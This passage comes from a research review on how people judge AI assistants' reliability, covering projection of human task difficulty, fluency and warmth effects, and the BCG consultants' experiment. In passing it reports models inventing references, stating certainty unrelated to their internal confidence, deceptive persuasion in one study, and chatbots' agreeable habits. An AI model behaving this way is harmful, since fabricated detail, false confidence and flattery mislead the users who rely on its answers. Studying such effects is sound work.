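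Similarity between problems may explain part of the 13 points. Participants always made predictions about a hard problem, and a hard problem that ChatGPT had solved resembled it more closely than an easy one did. Failures separate the two explanations, because failing an easy problem lowered predictions more, even though an easy problem resembles the hard one less. The 5 points are therefore better evidence of projection, though the effect is modest.

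GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current flagship model would presumably solve nearly all of these problems. The experiment is still relevant to how people reason about tasks where assistants make mistakes.

### Wrong beliefs that survive experience

Dreyfuss and Raux show why more use of the assistant may not correct such beliefs. In their model, a person decides whether to give an AI or a human each of two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard, and sees only the results of the choices she makes. If she fully projects, she can settle only on using the AI for both kinds or for neither. If she never uses it, she gets no evidence that she has underrated it. If she uses it only for the hard tasks and finds that it beats people there, she concludes that it is more able than people and must beat them on the easy tasks too.

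Economists call a stable outcome of this kind a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The person's choice is best given her belief, and her belief explains the results of that choice better than any other belief she is willing to consider, but all the beliefs she considers can still be wrong.

Suppose that people solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and an AI solves 66% of both. Someone choosing between them should use the AI only for the hard problems. But if she assumes the logistic curve that test designers commonly use to link ability to success, no single level of ability gives 66% on both kinds. The level that fits best implies 90% on the easy problems and 42% on the hard ones. Both figures are higher than people's, so she gives the AI everything. The AI keeps doing worse on the easy problems than she expects, but she has no better explanation as long as she assumes that the problems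 people find harder are also harder for the AI.

The model also predicts that, as an AI gradually improves, a person who projects starts using it later than she should and then uses it for too many tasks.

In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with those same success rates. Participants assigned each of 60 problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level, to either a random person or the AI, then saw whether the one they chose got it right. At the end, they chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. Among 59 people whose AI had a name and other features of an ordinary chatbot, 34% gave it both kinds of problem and 55% made the best choice. Among 58 people whose AI appeared as an anonymous "black box", the figures were 15% and 73%.

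The difference in over-adoption is between about 20 people and 9. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but no increase in correct choices. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled the school levels for the second sample to prevent this.

Some of the over-adoption may have been bad luck. If a participant gave 15 of the grade-school problems to people and 15 to the AI, the AI would do at least as well about 30% of the time by chance. The mistake also made little difference to the expected score. Giving the AI all 20 of the final problems would yield about 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best split. Giving it none would yield only 10.1, but this experiment was poorly suited to measuring under-adoption because the researchers chose success rates that would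 tempt people to overuse the AI. At most 11% of those who saw the ordinary chatbot could have rejected it entirely.

### Baffling mistakes from a parenting chatbot

Besides projecting human difficulty onto an AI, people may also project their sense of which misunderstandings are natural. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster. When a parent asks a question, Dewey finds the closest match in a stock of questions with staff-checked answers and shows the answer to that one. It therefore usually fails by giving a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or an answer about baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

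Dreyfuss and Raux labelled about 2,200 real conversations and looked for pairs in which two users asked the same thing in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. Other parents rated how useful the answers were and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the two answers were equally useless but one mistake was much more understandable than the other.

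In the summer of 2024, 905 current or expecting parents each read three conversations in which Dewey answered well, followed by two in which it failed. Of these parents, 451 saw more understandable failures and 454 saw more baffling ones. The baffling mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust ratings by 75% more. At the end, parents could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who saw understandable mistakes and 39% of those who saw baffling ones (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey something, or about 15 people against 6.

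Before the experiment, Raux (2024) published a plan, *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, that named the choice of link as the main outcome and later use only as something the researchers might also examine. The difference in link choice is therefore the firmer result, and it is large enough to matter to anyone running such a service.

It is harder to say whether the parents were wrong to react this way. They didn't know how Dewey finds its answers, and could reasonably take an answer about baby food as a sign that it understands nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux reply that Dewey is accurate overall, since parents rate a large majority of its answers as highly useful. Both groups judged the same chatbot, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain the extra drop. The parents may even have been harsher on the safer kind of mistake. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about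 baby food loses a few seconds, but may believe a wrong answer that is about car seats.

### Simple and complex diagrams

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) looked for human projection in how much people would pay to use an AI tool, and did not clearly find it. Their 577 American participants watched a tool turn written instructions into ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a fork or some other complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, starting with the simplest for some participants and the most complex for others.

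Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a series of new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time they used it and it drew the diagram correctly. For each diagram, the computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Since the bid decided only whether participants bought the chance and not what they paid, their best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

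Bids averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The difference is in the direction that projection predicts, though, and the margin of error includes an effect of about 3 cents, as large as the drop from one error to three.

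Bids were also an insensitive measure. A participant who expected the tool to keep up its success rate, and cared only about her average winnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Her bids would have fallen by 20 cents as the number of errors rose from one to five, but the actual bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, and many may have doubted their ability to do so well. Bids that changed so little with the number of errors were unlikely to reflect a subtler difference in which diagrams went wrong.

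A participant's average bid may also fail to show whether she took difficulty into account. If she noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams, she should have bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones. Her average could then match that of someone who had ignored difficulty.

Errors on easy diagrams did affect how useful participants expected AI to be, which a survey measured before and after the task (p = 0.036). People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid significantly less after five errors if the errors had been on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues had not planned that subgroup analysis, so its result is more a lead for further work than a finding.

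### Alignment and clarity

To explain why the easy errors had so little effect, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what its user already expects. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do. Unlike a person, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but everyone expects this and uses calculators without hesitation.

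An assistant that repaired all the designer's scripts and got all her sums wrong would be badly out of line with her expectations. But after a few days the pattern would be clear to her, and she could give it the scripts and do the sums on a calculator. She would have more trouble with an assistant that got a fifth of her sums wrong for no reason she could see. Alignment with a user's expectations makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are already right needs to see only a few results. Experience or a very obvious pattern can also produce clarity.

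On this account, errors on easy diagrams were misaligned but no less clear than errors on hard ones. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity, so in both cases the failures were grouped at one end of the series. If reliance depends mainly on clarity, bids should have been about the same for the two kinds of error.

Anthis and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and their experiment did not vary clarity. They suggest a follow-up that varies it, for instance by tying the errors to unusual characters in the diagram labels or scattering them at random. They expect an unclear pattern to put people off more than a misaligned one.

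Clarity would explain some of the disagreement with Dreyfuss and Raux. In the experiment on beliefs about ChatGPT, participants saw one result before revising their estimate, and had little to judge by except whether the problem looked hard. The people who watched the diagram tool saw ten results and then a summary that included the error rate. The 60-problem experiment fits this explanation less well, because its participants saw plenty of results and the kinds of problem were clearly labelled, yet a third of those with the ordinary chatbot still over-adopted.

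The tasks also differed much more in difficulty in the mathematics experiments. Only about 7% of adults failed the easy problems that ChatGPT solved, and 87% failed the hard ones. Most people could probably draw either a three-box or a seven-box diagram, given a little time, so failing at the simpler one may not look so absurd. The diagram tool also didn't converse, so people might have had less reason to judge it as they would a person.

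Opinions about ChatGPT may also have changed since Dreyfuss and Raux measured them in 2023, when most people had had little time to learn that it could fail at easy things. In the plan for the parenting experiment, Raux predicted weaker effects among people who knew AI systems well, and the unplanned result about people who seldom read about AI is consistent with that.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, mistakes on easy tasks lowered people's opinion of an AI somewhat more than mistakes on hard ones. The parents acted on that opinion when they chose between links, but it had little or no effect on how people bid on diagrams.

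### Expecting an AI to choose as people would

Mathematics problems have right answers, but much of the advice people want from an assistant depends on what they care about. The designer might ask how much of her deposit to give up to avoid a dispute. Someone who hates risk would settle for less than someone who doesn't mind an argument, and neither would be wrong. How hard people find such a question doesn't help them predict what an assistant will recommend, and they seem to rely on human preferences instead, particularly their own.

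He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 Americans make nine decisions for small amounts of money, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling the stake, or how much to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o when it was instructed to decide on behalf of a busy user, and earned a bonus for each close prediction. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what the participants had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also followed each participant's own choices. GPT-4o had no information about the participants, so its average choice was the same whoever was predicting it, and participants whose predictions differed could not all be right.

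He and colleagues call the first tendency anthropomorphic projection and the second self-projection, and combine them in one formula:

predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Here ρ measures self-projection, and *r* is the share of the actual difference between the AI's behaviour and people's that a person anticipates. Someone with accurate beliefs has a ρ of 0 and an *r* of 1. As an invented example, suppose people give the stranger 30 tokens on average and the AI gives 50. If ρ is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3, a participant who would give 10 tokens predicts that the AI will give 26, and one who would give 40 predicts 41.

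Participants had made their own choices a few minutes earlier, so some may have just repeated a number they remembered. But He and colleagues found that people's choices in *related* problems also predicted what they expected of the AI. This suggests that people were attributing their tastes to GPT-4o and not just repeating a number.

In September 2025, another 300 people predicted other participants' choices instead of GPT-4o's. Their own choices influenced their predictions about as much, but the predictions were substantially more accurate. Relying on one's own choice makes more sense when predicting people, because it is at least one example of how people choose. Participants with more experience of AI predicted GPT-4o no better, and He and colleagues found no evidence that they projected their own choices onto it much less.

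GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers had it answer without writing out its reasoning. Newer assistants may make choices closer to what people expect, and one that remembers its user could better match her tastes. He and colleagues think self-projection will last longer than anthropomorphic projection, because self-projection does not depend on how well the AI matches the average person.

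Both kinds of projection lead people to delegate too many decisions. In He and colleagues' model, a person can delegate a decision, make her usual choice, or work out what is best this time. Suppose her usual choice typically misses the best one by 10 units and an AI's choice misses it by 21. If she anticipates only half of the AI's error, she expects it to miss by 10.5 and does not delegate. She expects a new version that misses by 19 to miss by 9.5, so she delegates whenever working out the decision would take too much effort. She is then worse off than if she had made her usual choice, even though the AI has improved.

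Unusual tastes can protect a person from this. In the model, someone whose preferences are far enough from the average expects a poor match even though she projects, so she decides for herself. People slightly closer to the average still delegate, and can end up worse off than she does.

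## How fluent conversation raises trust in unrelated abilities

In human projection, people use what an assistant gets right or wrong on some tasks to judge how it will do on others. They also notice how it writes, and good writing may raise their opinion of unrelated abilities. Since a chatbot's users see its prose on nearly every task, such an effect could change their trust in all of its abilities at once.

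### The halo effect and ease of reading

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in a 1920 paper on workplace ratings. Army officers had rated their men separately on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Thorndike thought the ratings were correlated too strongly and too evenly for qualities that could be only loosely related. He concluded that the officers formed a general impression of each man and let it influence every rating.

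Correlations between ratings can't prove that one impression affects another, because an intelligent man may well be a better leader. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published an experiment that avoided this problem. Students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke with a foreign accent and behaved warmly in one film and coldly in the other. His looks and accent were the same in both, but students who saw the warm version tended to find them appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. The students did not realise that his manner had influenced them. Some even thought they disliked him because of his accent, when disliking him had made the accent irritating.

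Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true, though the colour had no bearing on whether they were. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), which applies this research to machine-written text, notes that relying on ease can be useful when ease goes along with something that matters. For example, a claim may be easy to read because it is familiar, and familiar because many people have found it true.

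### Two claims about fluency

Discussions of chatbots often treat two different effects as one. Suppose the assistant writes the web designer a clear, polite and well-organised letter to her landlord. She may trust the letter more because it reads well. This is a wording effect, a rise in trust in an answer caused by how the assistant words it. She may also conclude that such an articulate assistant can surely add up her budget. This is a fluency halo, a rise in trust in an assistant's other abilities caused by how well it converses or writes.

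A fluency halo occurs when an assistant's fluent conversation raises trust in its unrelated abilities. A wording effect occurs when fluent phrasing makes a particular answer more convincing. Only the halo carries trust from one task to another, so evidence of wording effects doesn't establish that halos exist. For example, a designer could be too impressed by every well-written letter the assistant produces and still check all of its arithmetic.

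A wording effect can lead to carry-over indirectly, though, if it makes her count wrong answers as right. Suppose she expects 60 in 100 tenancy answers to be right, as in the earlier worked example, and the assistant gets 6 of the next 10 right. If she could tell which ones, the Beta–Binomial model would leave her estimate at 60. If all ten read so well that she counts them as right, the model would raise it to 89. Reasoning soundly from this false record, she would think a rise of about 6 points was reasonable on unrelated tasks if the fraction to carry over is 0.2, and about 23 points if it is 0.8.

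A fluency halo could also arise without the user mistaking any failure for a success. After enjoying a chat about a film, where there are no right answers, she might expect the assistant to be better at arithmetic.

### Why good prose is weaker evidence in a language model

A person's wording is a reasonable clue to how much they know. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to describe pictures from categories such as basketball and classic rock, and tested their knowledge of each category with multiple-choice questions. Raters counted the specific statements in each description, such as the name of an author or a book he had written. People who scored above 90% on a category's questions made 1.68 such statements per description, compared with 0.55 for people who scored below 50%.

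People who knew more did not clearly write more words, but they did make a larger number of specific statements (the correlations with knowledge were 0.10 and 0.45). About 14% of the specific statements were false. Knowledgeable people made about as many false statements as others but many more statements in total, so a smaller share of theirs must have been false.

A clear letter is stronger evidence that its writer knows the subject when people who don't know it rarely write clearly. Suppose that half of the strangers who offer the designer written advice know tenancy law. If 80 in 100 of those who know it write a clear letter, and only 20 in 100 of the others do, a clear letter raises the chance that the writer knows the law from 50% to 80%. An assistant writes clearly almost regardless of what it knows. If half of its answers are right, and 99 in 100 of its right answers and 97 in 100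 of its wrong ones are clear, clarity raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 50.5%. These figures are invented, but they show how an assistant can write better than a stranger even though its clarity is weaker evidence of knowledge.

Good prose used to be hard to write without knowing the subject, so readers could take it as a sign of knowledge. Language models have made it easy to produce, but readers still trust it as they did before. *Beyond "Made with AI"* calls the result a "Fluency Trap".

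Specific detail has also become easy to produce. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, cite tests in which GPT-4 invented between 11% and 43% of the references it gave. An invented reference still has an author, a title and a year, the kind of details that distinguished the knowledgeable people in the picture experiment. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer ones still guess when they don't know the answer.

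A system can also converse fluently without reasoning well. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, gave people what its creator called an "illusion of understanding". *Language and Thought* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that an AI system could master language and still be unable to reason coherently, but also that language models are the only current AI systems with strong reasoning ability across many domains. On that view, fluent conversation is some evidence of general ability, because it suggests that a system is a language model and not something more limited. Someone who had only used clumsy automated phone menus had good reason to expect more of ChatGPT after one conversation in 2022. In the simple model of shared and specific ability, however, performance on one task should change trust in another only if it is surprising. Nearly every current assistant writes well, so good prose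 is weak evidence of whether an assistant is better or worse than the others.

### Explanation length and stated certainty

Most experiments on fluency test the effect of wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. Each participant read 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or trivia, along with the model's answers. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the three models got only 50% to 63% right.

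In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their normal style. Participants overestimated how often the models were right and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. A typical participant rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that was missing from their explanations.

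In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Participants had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in the briefest versions. The evidence was strong for both differences. The Bayes factor for long against short was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not.

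The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, a difference small enough to be chance. Processing fluency does not explain why length raised confidence, since nine words are easier to take in than a hundred. People may instead take a long explanation as a sign of effort or knowledge. Long explanations also give more reasons, so the experiment does not show that people respond to word count alone.

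Participants had little to judge by except the wording. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. People who can check the reasoning may be harder to impress, but participants who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging the answers.

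Stated certainty also strongly affected participants' confidence, which was highest for answers that began "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure" and lowest for "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues had told the models which phrase to use regardless of their internal probability, so the phrases did not show how confident the models were. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the phrase matched the internal probability, participants' confidence better matched whether the answers were correct. It seems reasonable for people to take expressions of certainty into account, and the problem is mainly assistants that sound sure whether or not they are.

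Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why assistants sound sure. Companies train models on the preferences of human raters, who tend to like detailed answers, so the training may reward explanations that are more convincing than they should be. A model also writes its explanation after committing to an answer, and may then produce whatever text best fits that answer. Neither reason depends on the subject of the question, so an assistant could sound equally sure about tenancy law and code.

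Explanations affect people's actions as well as their stated beliefs. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment by Rebholz and colleagues in which participants estimated quantities with numerical advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one. But they gave it less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor, so they were evidently paying some attention to the content.

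People may also become harder to mislead with experience. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared a language model with people who were paid to persuade others to choose particular answers. The model was more persuasive, which the paper attributes partly to a "confidence heuristic", the tendency to assume that confident speakers are knowledgeable. The model's more complex language did not fully account for its advantage. Over successive questions, people followed a deceptive model less and less but continued to follow a truthful one as much as before. If the effect of wording shrinks as wrong answers accumulate, people would mistake fewer wrong answers for successes and have less misplaced trust to carry over to other tasks.

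### Warmth

A friendly assistant could benefit from the same kind of halo effect as the warm lecturer. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. They could also search the web. The chatbot gave the same information to everyone, but in a neutral style to some participants and a warm style to others. The warm version began "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants rated its warmth at 5.7 out of 7 and the neutral version's at 4.8, so they evidently found the neutral version fairly friendly too.

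Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. The table converts their published coefficients into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a person with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one.

| Chatbot's answer | Odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot relative to the neutral one | Approximate 95% range |
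|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Right | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| All six questions | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.7 |

The effect of warmth is statistically significant only for wrong answers (p = 0.030), but the effect for right answers is almost the same size and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that warmth has a special effect on wrong answers. A simpler reading is that people were somewhat more willing to go along with a friendly chatbot whether or not it was right, though the estimate for all six questions could still be due to chance (p = 0.077). Their accuracy did not differ reliably between the two styles, which makes sense if warmth increased acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally.

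The experiment tested warmth rather than fluency and measured people's agreement with the answer on the screen, so it bears on the wording effect. Yazan and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. That experiment also involved only one kind of task.

### Voice

Many assistants now speak, with intonation and an accent that text lacks. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reviews evidence that people perceive synthetic speech as more humanlike than text, even when they know that the speaker is a machine. It cites an experiment by Voorveld and colleagues (2025) in which spoken replies were more persuasive than the equivalent text. The designer might have been more willing to accept her assistant's advice about the carpet if she had talked to it instead of typing, although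 this too would be a wording effect.

In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), people who had talked to a speech agent that hesitated, with fillers such as "um", rated it as more competent and dependable than people who had talked to a fluent agent rated theirs, although the fillers gave no information about the agent's real competence. The researchers had expected the opposite, because hesitation normally signals difficulty or uncertainty. They suggest that the hesitations suited the task and made the agent seem to be really working on it. If so, people may respond less to fluency itself than to whether a voice behaves as a thoughtful person would.

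### Language-model answers and search snippets

An experiment in January 2024 found that people trusted text written by a language model no more than short extracts from websites. It gave 199 Americans three obscure general-knowledge questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, each with an answer attributed to an "AI-assistant". Half saw text generated by ChatGPT. The others saw featured snippets, the website extracts that Google displays with its search results. Participants did not know which kind they saw, and they won or lost a few cents depending on whether their own answers were right.

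After the first question, average trust was 5.04 out of 7 for the language model's text and 4.99 for the snippets. With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 points, so the experiment rules out a large difference but not a slight one. Participants were no more likely to follow the language model's answers than the snippets on any of the three questions. Trust in both fell by similar amounts after participants learned that an answer was wrong.

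This is fair evidence against the idea that language models write especially convincingly, but weak evidence against the idea that fluent wording raises trust. Google's snippets come from websites, which are often well written. The experiment compared one fluent text with another, so fluent wording could have raised trust in both. To test for this, the researchers would have needed a clumsily written version of the same facts.

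The participants also only read their answers and could not ask questions. Yazan and colleagues summarise research by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible as a conversation than as static text, such as a Wikipedia article. They also cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people who used ChatGPT reported more trust than people who used Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. Conversation may therefore raise trust where polished text alone does not. But people in those experiments may have known which product they were using, so ChatGPT's reputation could explain some of the difference.

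None of these comparisons tests for a fluency halo, because nobody asked the participants to judge the assistant's ability at anything else.

### Attributed intelligence and attributed feeling

Conversation might create a halo by making people see a mind in the machine, which they then expect to be good at many things. Reinecke and colleagues argue that language is among the strongest cues people have that something is an agent. They describe an experiment in which a person talked to a box covered in brown fur, which replied in beeps, a far simpler exchange than a conversation with a chatbot. Infants of 12 to 13 months who had watched this exchange followed the box's "gaze" when it turned, as they would a person's.

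People can attribute intelligence to an AI without attributing much experience to it. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. The ratings fell into two groups, intelligence (including reasoning, memory, knowing and communication) and experience (including happiness, fear and guilt). On a scale from 1 to 100, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

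The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw an earlier participant's choice, which they believed was ChatGPT's, and could change their own. They switched in 58% of the cases where the advice disagreed with them. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent followed its advice much more often, and people who thought it more capable of feeling followed it slightly less often. Switching didn't help them, since the advice was right 62.5% of the time and their own first answers were right 62.7% of the time.

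People can say they trust an assistant more without relying on it more. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow it on the population questions, and perhaps slightly less likely (−0.10).

Colombatto and colleagues' result could fit a fluency halo, in which people impressed by how well ChatGPT communicates think it intelligent in general and so trust it on questions about populations, which have little to do with communication. Other explanations fit equally well. People who had found ChatGPT useful for facts, or who readily trust machines, might have both rated it as more intelligent and followed its advice. Participants did not converse with ChatGPT during the experiment, and the researchers did not vary how it wrote. The result does suggest that if fluent conversation raises reliance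 on an assistant for other tasks, it does so by making the assistant seem intelligent, not by making it seem to have feelings.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this division. In its analysis of more than 2,000 conversations, trust and perceived usefulness were higher when people rated the language model as more competent, warmer or better at understanding another person's state of mind. Seeming to share a person's feelings mainly predicted how close people felt to the model, and did not predict knowledge-related outcomes. The support is only partial because warmth, which is not a form of intelligence, also predicted trust.

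In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), how agreeably an assistant called Robin behaved affected how likeable and empathetic older adults found it, but the researchers detected no difference in its perceived intelligence (p = 0.91). Perceived intelligence depended instead on the kind of information Robin cited in its explanations. This result counts against a simple halo effect, in which liking an assistant raises every rating, as it did for the lecturer.

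A chatbot's style can affect how competent it seems when that style suggests clear thinking. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested eight versions of a chatbot with different expressed personalities. Participants rated its competence about a third of a point higher when it reasoned in a rational style, and lower by about the same amount when it was pessimistic. Differences in trust between the versions just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Competence ratings come closer to measuring a halo effect than ratings of a single answer do, because they concern the assistant as a whole, but they don't show what participants expected of it on a second task. Participants who found the rational chatbot more competent may have meant only that it seemed good at the conversation they had just had.

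### The search for a direct test

A direct test would vary how fluently an assistant converses on one task and measure trust in it on another. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done both. Research on people makes it plausible that fluent conversation raises trust in an assistant's unrelated abilities, but there is little evidence from AI assistants themselves.

Some studies come close to testing this. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people through several sessions with a chatbot, and their ratings of its competence rose slightly over time (a standardised effect of 0.15). The rise was the same whether or not the chatbot tailored its replies to them. They may have been judging its abilities from its conversation, but they may also have learned what it could do, or just got used to it. All of them talked to a fluent chatbot, so the study had no comparison with a less fluent one.

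In Dreyfuss and Raux's 60-problem experiment, people overused an AI with a name and chatbot features more than an anonymous "black box" with the same success rates. This is the closest to a direct test of whether fluent conversation raises trust in unrelated abilities, because the AIs differed in how they were presented. But both kinds of problem were mathematical, and giving an AI a name doesn't make its conversation fluent. People may also have treated the chatbot more like a person and expected it to find the same problems hard as humans do, without being more impressed by its abilities.

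*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots, describes how people who catch a chatbot's mistakes in their own field may go on trusting it in fields they can't check, a related pattern it calls "Gell-Mann amnesia". The term originally described newspaper readers who spot nonsense in an article about their own field but believe the rest of the newspaper. The paper suggests that chatbots' ease of use and habit of agreeing with users contribute to the pattern. If so, an agreeable manner would keep mistakes on one task from lowering users' trust on unrelated tasks. The paper doesn't test this experimentally, and it conflicts with the crop experiment, in which people who saw an AI fail on one crop used it less on the other. However, the crop AI only supplied numbers, without fluent prose that might have softened its mistakes.

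This would not be difficult to test. Participants would first chat with an assistant about something without right answers, such as a film, so that they couldn't mistake errors for successes. A random half would see fluent replies, and the rest would see replies with the same content, length and certainty but in clumsy, repetitive sentences.

Everyone would then estimate the chance that the assistant could do a long sum and answer a tenancy law question, and decide, with money at stake, whether to use its answers. Those answers would have to be bare, such as a number or a "yes", because a well-written explanation would reintroduce a wording effect. Any difference between the groups would be a fluency halo. Other participants could see the same answers with fluent or clumsy explanations, to measure the wording effect separately. Others could judge a *different* assistant after the chat, to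 show how much of the difference came from a good mood or a better opinion of AI in general.

Such a study would need to be large. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, even a large gap in the assistant's accuracy moved expectations for the next task by only about 5 points, and better prose would probably have a smaller effect. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 22 points, an experiment needs about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and about 1,200 in each group for a 2.5-point difference.

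Participants might reasonably take clumsy prose as a sign of an old or cheap model and expect worse arithmetic for that reason. Telling some of them, truthfully, that one model had written both styles of reply would remove this justification. If they still expected better arithmetic from the fluent replies, that halo effect would be harder to defend.

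## The consultants' experiment on tasks inside and outside the frontier

The experiments described so far mostly asked people to make small decisions online for small payments. Misplaced trust could do more harm at work, where one assistant may draft a press release and analyse a company's sales on the same morning. The best-known evidence about this comes from the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name, in which GPT-4 made management consultants better at developing a product but worse at solving a business case. Some accounts say the consultants trusted GPT-4 on the case because they had seen it succeed at other work, but the experiment did not test that.

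### Two groups and three levels of help

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the experiment in May and June 2023 with 758 people from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants. They randomly assigned 385 to develop a new product, a task for which pretests showed that GPT-4 could give useful answers from simple instructions. The other 373 worked on a business case that GPT-4 could not solve without a good deal of human guidance. Senior BCG staff designed both sets of tasks to resemble the firm's ordinary work.

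Every consultant first did a task similar to the main one without AI, to give the researchers a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned a third of the consultants to do the main task without AI, a third to use GPT-4 through a chat tool, and a third to use the same tool after an overview of how to write good prompts. Participation counted towards the consultants' annual bonuses, but the lowest-scoring 5% lost that credit.

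### The product task

Consultants in the product group imagined that they worked for a footwear company. They had 90 minutes for 18 questions that took a new shoe from first idea to launch, such as listing at least ten ideas for an underserved market, dividing customers into segments and writing a press release. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10. The last question was long enough to keep everyone busy until the end, so the researchers measured speed by how long consultants took to reach that question.

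| Group | Consultants | Average grade | Questions answered | Time to reach the last question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 130 | 4.4 | 82% | 84 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 129 | 5.7 | 91% | 61 minutes |
| GPT-4 and overview | 126 | 5.9 | 93% | 65 minutes |

Taken together, the two AI groups answered 12.2% more questions than the group without AI, were 25.1% faster and received grades about 32% higher. A percentage gain on a scale from 1 to 10 is hard to interpret because the scale has no true zero. The published test statistics are clearer, and imply that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 had a higher average grade than a randomly chosen one without it about 93% of the time, or 98% if the consultant with GPT-4 also had the overview.

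Consultants who had done badly on the warm-up seemed to gain the most. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives improvements of 31% for the lower half and 11% for the upper half. These figures compare the AI users' grades on the main task with their own earlier grades. A reader of One Useful Thing, a newsletter by Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, pointed out that part of the difference may therefore be regression to the mean. Some people in the lower half had probably had a bad half-hour and would have improved without help.

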